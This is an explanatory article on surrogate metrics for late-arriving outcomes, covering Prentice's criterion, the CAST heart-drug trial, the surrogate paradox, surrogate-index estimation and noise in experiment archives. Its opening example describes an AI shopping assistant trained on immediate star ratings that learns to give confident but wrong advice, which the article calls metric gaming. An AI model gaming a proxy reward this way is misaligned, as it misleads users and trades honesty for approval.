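# Surrogate metrics and credit assignment for outcomes that arrive late

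## Why learning systems are trained on early signals

A surrogate metric is an early measurement that people use in place of a result they care about but would have to wait for. Physicians use surrogates to judge drugs, website operators use them to judge design changes, and AI developers use them to train models. Credit assignment is the related problem of working out how much each of many earlier actions contributed to a late result.

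Suppose a shopper asks an online store's AI assistant whether a certain laptop can run a video-editing program, and the assistant confidently says yes. The shopper gives the conversation five stars and buys the laptop, but two weeks later finds that the program crashes on any clip longer than a minute. The long-run outcome is whether the laptop met the shopper's need, and the star rating is a surrogate for it. If the store trains its assistant on star ratings, this conversation counts as a success, and the next shopper with the same question becomes more likely to get the same answer. Training on the long-run outcome would count the conversation as a failure, but the store learns that outcome late, and for many buyers it never does.

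### The two costs of waiting

Waiting for outcomes slows learning. A team with a one-week signal can try, measure and revise something about fifty times a year, compared with twice for a team that waits six months for each outcome. Long medical trials give good evidence, but *Hard, harder, hardest* points out that they also hold up research, because scientists must wait for the results before they know how to improve the treatment. The mismatch is greater on the web. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the knowledge of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Tests on these platforms typically last between three days and three months, while the business results that matter to the platforms appear by the quarter or the year. A platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs at least 10,000 tests a year, and some run over 100,000,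 which is too many to hold each change in place for a year.

Waiting also makes each outcome a noisier signal, because unrelated events affect it in the meantime. The laptop buyer may switch to a different program, get help from a friend or drop the machine. *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) reports a similar concern in medicine, that later treatments and competing causes of death can obscure a treatment's effect on a distant outcome such as survival, so events closer to the treatment are easier to interpret. The number of people a comparison needs grows with the square of the spread in their outcomes. If a year of unrelated events doubles that spread, a team needs four times as many people to detect the same effect.

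### Experiments, policies and rewards

The standard way to find out what a change does is a randomised experiment, which web companies call an A/B test. The experimenter randomly splits people into two groups and gives the change to one of them. Because the split is random, the groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. The experimenter can therefore attribute a difference in results to the change, allowing for chance differences, which shrink as the groups grow. The treatment effect is the average difference that the change causes. If 62 percent of buyers keep their laptops after talking to a new assistant and 58 percent do after talking to the old one, the estimated treatment effect is four percentage points. Randomisation protects against systematic error, but the experimenter still has to wait to find out who keeps their laptop.

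An A/B test compares existing versions, while reinforcement learning uses scores to produce new behaviour. It trains a policy, a rule that sets how likely the system is to take each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the text it writes next. A reward is a number that scores the outcome. Over many rounds, training adjusts the policy to make actions with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely.

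People cannot score millions of answers by hand, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first collect a smaller set of human judgements, typically about which of two answers to the same question is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and use its output as the reward when they train the language model. A reward model could also be trained to predict long-run outcomes, if someone had recorded them. But raters usually judge an answer without seeing its consequences, so the reward model predicts their approval.

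### Three kinds of early stand-in

The simplest stand-in is a single metric, such as clicks, return visits or a blood test. In the standard problem that Sigerson and colleagues describe, a platform changes its ranking algorithm and wants to know the effect on daily active users after six months, but has only seven days of clicks, comments and visits. One natural choice is an autosurrogate, which is the long-run metric measured early, here as activity in the first week. Autosurrogates are easy to understand but not always available. Most customers of a travel site book rarely, so a week of bookings gives the site little information about them, and it needs other signs of intent.

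A model can combine early signs into a prediction of the outcome. The analyst finds people in past records who resembled today's users and behaved as they did in the first week, then computes how those people fared later. The resulting prediction is called a surrogate index, and it draws on several early measurements and some background facts. The analyst can compare its predictions with outcomes that are already known. Using it in a new experiment requires assumptions, most importantly that the early measurements capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome.

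The stand-in may also be a judgement by a person or another AI model, who reads the advice and estimates how things will turn out. A judge can use knowledge that click logs don't contain, such as the fact that video editing needs a good graphics chip. But nobody has fitted the judgement to recorded outcomes, and its accuracy is limited by what the judge knows and can see. Star ratings are a weak form of judgement, since a shopper who gives five stars may be predicting that the laptop will work or only thanking the assistant for a pleasant chat.

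### How approval comes apart from outcome

Immediate approval is a rating given at the end of an interaction, before anyone knows the consequences. Suppose a store's AI assistant can't tell whether a laptop will run the program a shopper needs, and that in such cases the laptop runs it six times out of ten. A confident yes gets an average of 4.8 stars, while an honest "I can't confirm that, check the software maker's requirements" gets 3.9. Training on these ratings pushes the assistant toward the confident yes, although four in ten of the shoppers who follow it end up with the wrong machine. Hindsight feedback is a rating from someone who has seen what followed. If the shoppers rate the confident yes a month later, and the lucky ones still give 4.8 stars but the unlucky ones give 1, its average drops to about 3.3. If the honest answer keeps its 3.9, training now pushes the assistant toward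 it.

Immediate approval depends on what the evaluator can see at the end of the conversation, so a system can raise it either by giving better advice or by making the same advice look better. Training strengthens whatever raised the score, without distinguishing between the two, and it is often easier to sound confident than to be knowledgeable. Raising a surrogate in a way that does not improve the long-run outcome is called metric gaming, and in this example it requires no intention to deceive.

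Approval and outcomes have diverged in this way in experiments. In *RLHS* (2025), AI consultants trained on ratings given after simulated outcomes served users better than those trained on immediate feedback. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), relationship-seeking chatbots briefly improved people's mood but not their psychosocial health.

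### Prentice's criterion

Medical statisticians had to decide what makes a surrogate trustworthy long before chatbots were trained on ratings. In the late 1980s, many researchers accepted an early measurement as a surrogate if it correlated well enough with the "true endpoint", the outcome a trial ultimately aims to assess. Prentice thought this standard was too loose. Under his definition, a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true endpoint. This requires the surrogate to carry some information about the endpoint. It also requires that, once we know how the surrogate has developed in a patient, knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve the forecast of the endpoint.

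A measurement is therefore a surrogate only for a particular comparison of treatments. Prentice observed that blood pressure may work for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to work for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking records might work for comparing two educational programmes to prevent lung cancer, but they are useless for judging a preventive drug, which would act without changing anyone's smoking. Tumour shrinkage fails as a surrogate for survival if one of the drugs is toxic enough to kill patients through effects unrelated to the tumour.

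His longest example shows how hard the criterion is to meet. Researchers wanted to judge breast cancer screening by the number of advanced cancers, without waiting for deaths. For this to work, the definition of "advanced" has to be wide enough that women outside it face almost no risk of dying of the disease, but narrow enough that women inside it face the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Widening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, describes Prentice's criteria as still important as a concept but of limited use in practice.

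### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Prentice's paper appeared in April 1989. Four months later, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a result that has been the standard warning about surrogates ever since.

Heart attack survivors who have many extra, out-of-step heartbeats are at unusually high risk of sudden death. By the 1980s, drugs could suppress the extra beats. Doctors reasoned that the drugs should prevent sudden deaths and wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions, as Mike Lauer, a deputy director of the US National Institutes of Health, recounts in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). Many thought it would be unethical to test the drugs against a placebo, because that meant withholding a treatment they considered obviously effective.

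The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) ran the test anyway. Patients qualified if they had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first tried the drugs openly. According to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80 percent, and whose runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90 percent, went on to the second stage. These patients were randomly assigned a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had entered this stage by the end of March 1989. Every patient in the drug group had already shown that a drug worked on the surrogate, so an initial failure to suppress the extra beats could not explain a bad outcome.

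After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide (7.7 percent) had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). That is roughly one additional death for every 21 patients treated. Deaths from irregular heartbeats and non-fatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs were meant to prevent, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until the investigators stopped that one too because of excess deaths.

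The finding concerns patients with few symptoms after a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have since applied it to other heart conditions without direct evidence. The finding did show decisively that the surrogate failed, since the drugs would have looked successful in a trial that counted only extra beats.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) coined the term "surrogate paradox" in *Criteria for surrogate end points* for cases where a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome itself worse.

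The trial did not establish how the heart drugs killed, but its death rates narrow the possibilities. If removing the extra beats did help, and would by itself have cut deaths from 3.0 to 2.5 per hundred, then the drugs' other effects must have added 5.2, since 7.7 per hundred died. If the extra beats were instead only a sign of a damaged heart, and the damage caused the sudden deaths, then removing the beats would have changed nothing, and the other effects must have added the full increase of 4.7 per hundred. In both cases, the drugs did harm that the count of extra beats did not measure. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) treats both situations, a direct effect of the treatment on the outcome and a common cause of the surrogate and the outcome, as reasons not to trust a surrogate merely because it predicts the outcome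 well.

The paradox can arise even without a side route or a common cause, because averages do not chain together. Imagine a study app that people judge by hours of study:

| | Share of students | App's effect on weekly hours | Effect of one more hour on marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overworked students | 70% | +1 | −1 |
| Students who study little | 30% | −1 | +4 |
| Average over all students | | +0.4 | +0.5 |

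The app raises study time on average, and an extra hour for everyone would raise marks on average. But the app adds hours where they lower marks and removes them where they raise marks, so the average mark falls by 1.9. Chen and colleagues proved that surrogates can satisfy several formal criteria and still fail in this way. Prentice's definition also allows this because it concerns whether a treatment affects the outcome, not the direction of that effect.

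Online platforms have also seen reversals. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment that gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that hold back clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4 percent more posts shown to them. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. The workshop's experts considered such reversals rare and suspected that they are overrepresented in published work because they make better stories. They expected trouble mainly with changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. Advice raises the same concern as content quality, since people often discover that it was poor only after acting on it.

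## Estimating a long-run effect from early signals in past records

Several early measurements can capture more of a treatment's effect than a single surrogate, but researchers then have to decide how much weight to give each one. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores and lower reading scores, it is unclear whether smaller classes help pupils earn more as adults. Researchers often settle such conflicts by informal judgement. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) take the weights from past records instead. Their method had circulated as a working paper since 2019, so some tests of it predate the published article.

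### The procedure

The method needs two datasets. The first comes from the experiment and contains each person's treatment, surrogates and background facts, but not the long-run outcome, which is not yet known. The second contains past records of different people, with the same surrogates and background facts plus the long-run outcome. The past records don't need to show who received the treatment, and if the treatment is new, none of the people in them received it.

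Write W for the treatment (1 for people who get it, 0 for people who don't), S for the surrogates, X for the background facts and Y for the long-run outcome. The analyst first uses the past records to fit the surrogate index, which predicts Y from S and X:

μ(s, x) = the average Y of people in the past records with S = s and X = x

The analyst then computes the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the two groups. If a coin flip decided who got the treatment, the estimate is

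estimated effect = E[μ(S, X) | W = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0]

where E stands for an average over people in the experiment. If the chance of treatment depended on background facts such as age, the analyst compares people with the same background and then averages the differences.

With a linear prediction model, the estimate is a short sum. The analyst multiplies the treatment's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's weight in the regression and adds up the results:

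estimated effect = γ₁ × (effect on S₁) + γ₂ × (effect on S₂) + …

Suppose a laptop store wants to know how many buyers will still be using their laptop after a year. In its past records, each complaint in the first two weeks is associated with a 20-percentage-point lower chance that the buyer still uses the laptop after a year, and each day of use in those weeks is associated with a 2-point higher chance. In an experiment, a new AI assistant reduces complaints by 0.1 per buyer and adds half a day of use. The estimated long-run effect is (−20 × −0.1) + (2 × 0.5), or 3 percentage points.

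An estimate based on the index can also have a smaller standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) than one based on the outcome itself, because the index leaves out later accidents such as a dropped laptop. But the standard error does not include errors from false assumptions, and the method makes three strong assumptions.

### What the assumptions rule out

Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same background facts, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Random assignment guarantees this, but the assumption fails if, for example, especially ambitious people sign up for a training programme.

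The surrogacy assumption is that W doesn't help predict Y once S and X are known. This is Prentice's criterion with background facts added. It rules out any effect that bypasses the surrogates. Smaller classes, for example, may raise earnings by building social skills that tests don't capture. Using several surrogates makes the assumption more plausible, since a mathematics score, a language score and a measure of social skills together miss fewer of the ways class size can affect earnings than any one of them alone. Similarly, measuring time spent on a website as well as clicks can partly correct for clicks that come from clickbait.

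Comparability means that people with the same surrogates and background facts have the same distribution of outcomes in the past records and in the experiment. It fails, for example, if a recession has made early jobs less secure than they were when the past records were collected. Athey and colleagues observe that earlier work on surrogates relied on this assumption but rarely stated it. The past records must also include people like those in the experiment. If a study app leads some students to study 60 hours a week and no past student did so, any prediction of their results is a guess.

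*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy and comparability as assumptions that the link between early and late results stays constant. Surrogacy means the link is the same with and without the treatment, and comparability means it is the same in the old data and the new.

Together, the assumptions justify the procedure. Surrogacy means that the expected outcome of a person in the experiment depends only on their surrogates and background, and comparability means that the past records give the right value for that expectation. The index is therefore an unbiased forecast for people in both groups. Unconfoundedness then implies that the difference between the groups' average forecasts is the effect of the treatment.

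No analysis of these two datasets can show that the assumptions are false, because surrogacy concerns the treatment and the outcome together, and neither dataset contains both. Whatever the data look like, they fit an imaginable world in which every assumption holds. In that world, each person in the experiment has the outcome of a randomly chosen person from the past records with the same surrogates and background. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) also notes that analysts cannot check surrogacy directly in such data.

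### Two sources of error

When surrogacy or comparability fails, the procedure still estimates the treatment's effect on the predicted outcome. Athey and colleagues derive formulas for the gap between this effect and the true long-run effect. The formulas use the surrogate score ρ, the chance that a person in the experiment with given surrogates and background received the treatment. When the surrogates don't help predict who was treated, ρ equals p, the share of all participants who were treated, and when they predict it almost perfectly, ρ is close to 0 or 1.

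If surrogacy fails but comparability holds, the error in a randomised experiment is

true effect − estimate = E[(μ₁ − μ₀) × ρ(1 − ρ) / (p(1 − p))]

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the expected outcomes with and without the treatment for people who have the same surrogates and background. Suppose half the participants get the treatment, and it adds 3 points to the outcome by a route that the surrogates miss. If ρ is 0.4 for half the participants and 0.6 for the rest, the fraction is 0.24/0.25, and the estimate is 2.9 points too low. If ρ is instead 0.1 for half and 0.9 for the rest, the estimate is only 1.1 points too low. The shortfall is less than 3 points because comparability implies that the past records contain the same mix of treated and untreated people at each value of the surrogates as the experiment does, so the index already includes part of the missing effect. If the treatment is new, nobody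 in the past records received it, and the index misses the full 3 points.

If comparability fails but surrogacy holds, the error is

true effect − estimate = E[(μ_E − μ_O) × (ρ − p) / (p(1 − p))]

where μ_E is the expected outcome for given surrogates and background in the experiment, and μ_O is the same quantity in the past records. The factor ρ − p is positive for people whose surrogates look like those of the treatment group, negative for the others, and zero on average. A uniform gap therefore cancels out. If this year's laptops are simply better and every buyer is 5 points likelier to keep using one, the estimated effect of the assistant is still right. The error comes from gaps that vary with the surrogates. If each early complaint now lowers the chance of long-term use by 30 points instead of 20, the assistant's true effect is 4 points and the index still gives 3.

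### Nine years of job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, a trial randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers tracked their employment for 36 quarters. The Riverside programme urged people to take any job they could find. Over the nine years, it raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

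Athey and colleagues set aside the long-run outcomes from Riverside to imitate a team that can't wait nine years. They used 13,725 people from GAIN trials in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as past records, ignoring who had received the programme there. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. They compared the index with an autosurrogate, the programme's average effect on employment so far. All figures below are in percentage points, and the true effect is 6.4.

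| Quarters of early data | Autosurrogate | Surrogate index | Effect of treatment once surrogates are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | −0.4 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | −0.5 |

After six quarters, the autosurrogate is nearly twice the true effect, because the programme got people into work quickly but its advantage faded. It takes more than 25 quarters to come within two standard errors of the true effect. The index corrects for the fading by weighting early employment according to how much later employment it predicted in the other three counties. But after one quarter the index is far too low, because the programme's effect on employment was still growing and one quarter of records gave little indication of that growth.

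The last column tests surrogacy directly. Athey and colleagues restored the Riverside outcomes and ran a regression to see whether the treatment still predicted long-run employment once the surrogates and background facts were known, which it should not do if surrogacy holds. With three or fewer quarters of surrogate data, it clearly did. With six, the remaining effect was small enough to be chance. In every row, the index estimate and the remaining effect add up to between 5.9 and 6.7 points, close to the true effect of 6.4. The index missed about as much of the effect as bypassed the surrogates, as expected from the first error formula.

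The results for earnings were similar. The programme raised quarterly earnings by $249 on average. With six quarters of data, the index gave $239 and the autosurrogate $327. For employment, the standard error was 35 percent smaller with the six-quarter index than with nine years of actual outcomes.

Comparability held up less well. Among people with the same six quarters of surrogates and the same background, long-run employment was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than elsewhere, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The second error formula may explain why the index worked anyway, since a uniform gap between Riverside and the other counties cancels out. The test is designed to detect a uniform gap, and would not necessarily detect the harmful kind, in which an early job predicts more long-run employment in one county than in another.

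A team in the 1980s could not have run these tests, because they require the nine-year outcomes. It would have seen the index climb from 1.1 to 3.3 to 4.7 without knowing where to stop. With six quarters of surrogates, the effect could lie anywhere between −18.6 and 12.4 points if the surrogacy assumption is dropped, or between −7.6 and 19.4 points if comparability is dropped instead. The team could at least have checked the method on intermediate results, for instance by predicting employment in the second year from the first two quarters.

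Athey and colleagues propose a public library that records, for each type of intervention, the smallest set of surrogates that has matched long-run results. For job training, the entry from GAIN would be six quarters of employment and earnings data. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) reused the GAIN data to estimate which people benefit most, and its errors also shrank as it added quarters. But one programme in one state is limited evidence for a general rule, and a training scheme that keeps people in class for two years would show little effect after six quarters.

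### Nine trials in development economics

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a broader test of the surrogate index on nine randomised trials from Latin America, South Asia and East Africa, with outcomes from 5 to 20 years after treatment. The interventions included cash grants in Sri Lanka and Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. For each trial, they estimated the long-run effect from the actual outcomes, then removed those outcomes, estimated the effect again with a surrogate index, and compared the two estimates. They repeated this with several prediction methods, from a regression on the single best surrogate to machine learning.

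Every method underestimated positive effects, by 0.05 standard deviations on average. Bernard and colleagues attribute this to missing surrogates and to bias in the prediction models. They found some evidence that the error was smaller for simpler interventions, but no sign that it depended on how accurately the model predicted outcomes in the past records. A model can predict well because people's circumstances are stable, and still fail to capture how a treatment works.

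Bernard and colleagues suggest reading the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That is safe only for treatments that help. In an online discussion of *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, one of the three researchers replied that the bias is an empirical finding, and that their explanation would also fit a tendency for the index to pull all effects towards zero. If it does, the index makes harmful treatments look less harmful than they are, so it is not a lower bound on their effects.

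The index was more precise, with standard errors on average 52 percent as large as those from the actual outcomes. This added precision outweighs the bias in smaller trials. With a bias of 0.05, the index has the smaller expected squared error when the standard error from actual outcomes is above about 0.06 standard deviations, which means fewer than about 1,200 people in a simple trial with two equal groups. In larger trials, the actual outcomes are better if one can wait for them.

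*Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of whether to assume surrogacy, and for which surrogates. The procedure requires long-run outcomes for at least some participants. It computes one estimate that does not assume surrogacy and several that do, each with a different set of surrogates. It treats the first as a reference, estimates the squared error of each candidate from its variance and its distance from the reference, and picks the candidate with the smallest estimated error. The paper also shows that assuming surrogacy improves precision most when the surrogates leave much of the outcome unexplained, because surrogates that predict the outcome almost perfectly leave little noise to remove.

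### Hidden causes of both surrogate and outcome

A job programme might affect later employment only by getting people into early jobs, which the analyst observes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that surrogacy can still fail if something unobserved affects both the surrogate and the outcome.

Motivation is a likely example. Suppose people with an early job are 30 percentage points more likely to be working five years later, but 12 of those points exist because motivated people tend to find early jobs and also stay in work. A programme that places people in jobs does not make them more motivated, so each extra early job raises the chance of working five years later by only 18 points. If the programme raises early employment by 10 points, the true long-run effect is 1.8 points, while the index gives 3. Treatment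 also helps predict later employment even among people who all have an early job, because those in the control group found theirs without help and so are probably more motivated and have better prospects. If the programme also does some harm, the overestimate can hide it and produce a surrogate paradox.

Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, try to correct for such hidden causes using two kinds of imperfect measure. The first, such as a test of ability taken before the programme, must be related to the hidden cause but unaffected by the treatment and the surrogates, and the analyst needs it in both datasets. Adding the test score as an ordinary background fact would remove only part of the problem, because the score measures ability with error. The second kind, such as a survey of people's confidence in searching for work, may respond to the programme but must not affect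 later earnings once the employment history is known. The analyst needs it only in the past records, and can then use the relation between the two measures to separate the hidden cause from the noise in either one.

Hung and Chen applied the method to Job Corps, a US training programme. Its estimates closely matched the experimental results where hidden causes biased the standard index. However, the method replaces one untestable assumption with others. For example, a confident person might negotiate a better salary, which would make the confidence survey invalid. The method also still assumes that the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the surrogates.

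*Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2021) explains that the analyst needs surrogacy when the long-run data do not show who received the treatment, but can replace it with other assumptions when they do. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (2022) uses long-run data that include treatment to account for lasting hidden confounders. On partly synthetic job-training data, its estimates had smaller errors than those from methods that ignore these confounders. This approach does not help with a new treatment, since no long-run records of it exist.

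### Treatments that continue after measurement stops

The later effects of a training course come from what people gained during it, but a redesigned app keeps affecting its users every day. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, show that the surrogate index accounts for a continuing treatment like this only until the surrogates are last measured. It predicts users' later outcomes from past records of people who never had the new design, as if the design had been switched off at that point.

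The resulting error can be large. For example, an app might keep 80 percent of its active users from one month to the next, with those who leave never returning. A new design raises the rate to 90 percent. After a year, 28.2 percent of users remain with the new design and 6.9 percent with the old one, a difference of 21.4 points before rounding. An index based on activity after one month uses the 90 percent rate for the first month but the old rate for the other eleven. It predicts that 7.7 percent will remain, an effect of 0.9 points.

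Tran and colleagues, who work at Netflix, drop the past records and learn from the experiment how users change from one period to the next. They describe each user at a given time by a state, such as how long and how actively the person has used the service. For each state s and treatment a, they estimate the outcome y in the current period and the state s′ that follows. They then compute the total value of later outcomes from a rule that refers to itself:

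q(s, a) = E[y | s, a] + γ × E[q(s′, a′)]

The value of a state is this period's expected outcome plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. Here a′ is the treatment in the next period. Comparing the values with the treatment on and off gives the long-run effect. In the app example, the method would estimate the 90 percent rate from the first month and apply it to the rest of the year.

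The projection requires the state to contain everything about a user that matters for what comes next, and the treatment to keep working in the same way. If users like the new design only because it is new, and retention drops back to 80 percent in the second month, the projection gives 21.4 points but the true effect is 0.9 points, as the index predicted.

The evidence so far comes from simulations. In a model of a streaming service where treatments lasted from one period to effectively forever, the new method's estimates tracked the true effect using two periods of experimental data. An index based on the same short experiment gave the same estimate for every duration. The method also did well on a simulator of sepsis treatment, although its estimates were worse for short treatments. When Tran and colleagues hid part of the state that drives later outcomes, the method severely underestimated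 the effect. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) also extends surrogates over time for continuing treatments, and its estimates were likewise better with a fuller set of surrogates.

The opposite mistake occurs when people in the past records received later help that new participants will not get. For example, if a company gave its most promising customers extra support, the index includes the benefits of that support in the value it assigns to early signs of promise. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) shows that this exaggerates the effect of a new treatment, and proposes estimating the effect of the later support separately and subtracting it from the past outcomes before fitting the index.

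### Unknown departures from surrogacy

An analyst often suspects that the surrogates miss something but can't name or measure it. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026) calculate how the estimate changes as the departure from surrogacy grows.

Imagine that an experiment includes ten people with identical surrogates and background, five of whom received the treatment. Under comparability, past records show how outcomes are distributed among such people. In this example, the ten outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 9, but the data don't show which of them belong to the treated people. Under surrogacy, the outcomes are split between the two groups at random, so each group has an expected average of 4.5. Without surrogacy, the treated group could have the five highest outcomes and average 7 while the untreated group averages 2, or the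 reverse. The missing effect among these ten people therefore lies between −5 and 5.

Fan and colleagues repeat this for every combination of surrogates and background and also cover the cases between the extremes. They express the remaining link between treatment and outcome as Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 under surrogacy. Each value of tau gives an estimated long-run effect. Athey and colleagues had stated that without surrogacy, the data cannot rule out any effect, however large, when the outcome has no upper or lower limit. Fan and colleagues dispute this because, under comparability, the past records already show the distribution of outcomes.

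Sometimes the analyst knows the direction of the departure, which narrows the range. If smaller classes also build skills that tests miss, and those skills raise earnings, the index understates the benefit and gives a lower bound. The index overstates the benefit of some hormone therapies, because they lower LDL cholesterol, which normally goes with less heart disease, but raise the risk of heart disease in other ways.

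Fan and colleagues applied the method to an anti-poverty programme in Pakistan that gave productive assets to randomly chosen households. The data cover 446 households that received assets and 408 that did not. The surrogates were five measures taken after two years, including consumption, food security and borrowing, and the outcome was the value of household assets after three years. To recreate the usual problem, in which no single dataset records both the treatment and the outcome, they split the sample in two and removed the outcome data from one half and the treatment data from the other.

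Without surrogacy, the effect could be anywhere from −$131.80 to $148.80. Under surrogacy, the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it became clearly positive once tau exceeded about 0.032. A link that weak would be very hard to rule out from general knowledge about poverty programmes, even though the surrogates preceded the outcome by only one year. The analysis assumes comparability throughout, so the full uncertainty is wider. Completed experiments on similar treatments can narrow the plausible range of tau, because they record the treatment, the surrogates and the outcome for the same people.

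## Learning a surrogate from past experiments and testing it

A surrogate index fitted to past records rests on assumptions that analysts cannot test with those records. Large online platforms also have archives of finished experiments, which include the treatment, the early measurements and a later outcome for the same people. Analysts can use these archives to learn how effects on early signals have related to effects on later outcomes, and to check how often a surrogate would have led to the right decision.

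### Why platforms prefer experiments to user records

The hidden causes that can bias an index for job programmes are also common on platforms. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of free time, which leads subscribers of a streaming service both to watch more and to keep their subscriptions. Sigerson and colleagues report that participants from media companies at the 2026 workshop of platform experts doubted that anyone could fully remove this kind of confounding.

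They also cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, which varied how many advertisements listeners heard. Researchers compared its results with estimates from observational methods, some of which used detailed background facts or followed the same listeners over time. The observational estimates of long-term effects were often biased, and some had the wrong sign. An index fitted to user records could be biased in the same way, because it also learns from differences between people that were not randomly assigned.

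Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of free time on average. Each past experiment therefore gives two numbers, its effect on the surrogate and its effect on the long-run outcome. The analyst can plot each experiment as a point and fit a line. If experiments that added an hour of weekly viewing typically raised the share of subscribers who stayed by 2 percentage points, a new change that adds half an hour should raise that share by about 1 percentage point.

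This approach needs many experiments. Estimating weights for five surrogates takes at least five long-run experiments, and in practice many more. These experiments should also resemble the new one. The workshop's participants warned that an index learned from tests of notifications could badly mislead a team that is changing a ranking algorithm. Even within one class of experiments, a surrogate can stop predicting the long-run outcome if a team finds a new way to change the surrogate, such as sending a notification every seventh day to raise activity on day 7.

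### Noise that looks like a relationship

The fitted line can be badly wrong even with thousands of experiments. Random assignment balances the groups only on average, so in any single experiment one group will have slightly more heavy users by chance. Heavy users click more and stay longer, so that group shows small rises in both clicks and retention, although the tested change caused neither.

A placebo test shows the problem. The analyst takes real experiments and randomly reshuffles who belongs to which group, so the true effects are zero. But when the analyst plots the estimated effects on clicks against those on retention, the points still slope clearly upward, because both estimates in each experiment come from the same people.

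For experiments with m people in each group, the pattern of estimated effects has two sources:

covariance of estimated effects = Λ + 2Ω/m

Λ describes how the true effects on the metrics vary together across experiments, and Ω describes how the metrics themselves vary together across people. Adding experiments makes the estimate of the sum more precise but does not shrink the noise term, which depends only on the size of each experiment.

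Noise in the estimated effects can give the fitted slope the wrong sign. Suppose that changes which raise clicks, such as clickbait, tend to drive users away. The true effects on clicks have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5 with the true effects on retention, so the correct slope is −0.5. If noise adds 3 to the variance and 2 to the covariance with a million people per group, the fitted slope is (−0.5 + 2)/(1 + 3), or about 0.38, and the platform would wrongly conclude that clickbait keeps users. With ten million people per group, the noise adds a tenth as much to each, and the slope is about −0.23, which has the right sign but is still less than half the correct size.

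Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, measured this bias at Netflix. They plotted estimated effects on a short-term and a long-term metric for 96 treatment-control comparisons. When they reduced each experiment to one million users, the fitted slope was about 50 percent larger than with 15 million.

### Three ways to remove the noise

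The most direct remedy is to subtract the noise. Analysts can estimate Ω very precisely because it describes differences between people, and a platform has millions of users. In the clickbait example, subtracting 3 from the variance and 2 from the covariance recovers the correct slope of −0.5. On the Netflix data, this correction reduced the typical bias in the covariance by about 63 percent. The correction assumes that the noise has the same structure in every experiment, which is often reasonable when they all draw on the same user base.

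Experiment splitting needs no estimate of the noise. The analyst randomly divides the people in each experiment into two halves, then measures the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on retention in the other. An accidental surplus of heavy users in one half tells nothing about the other half, so the two errors are unrelated. An ordinary regression on these numbers would still give too flat a slope, because noise in the measured effect on clicks inflates the variance in the denominator. In the example, each half has twice the noise variance, and the slope would be −0.5/(1 + 6), or −0.07. The analyst therefore also estimates the variance across halves, by multiplying the effect on clicks in one half by the effect on clicks in the other:

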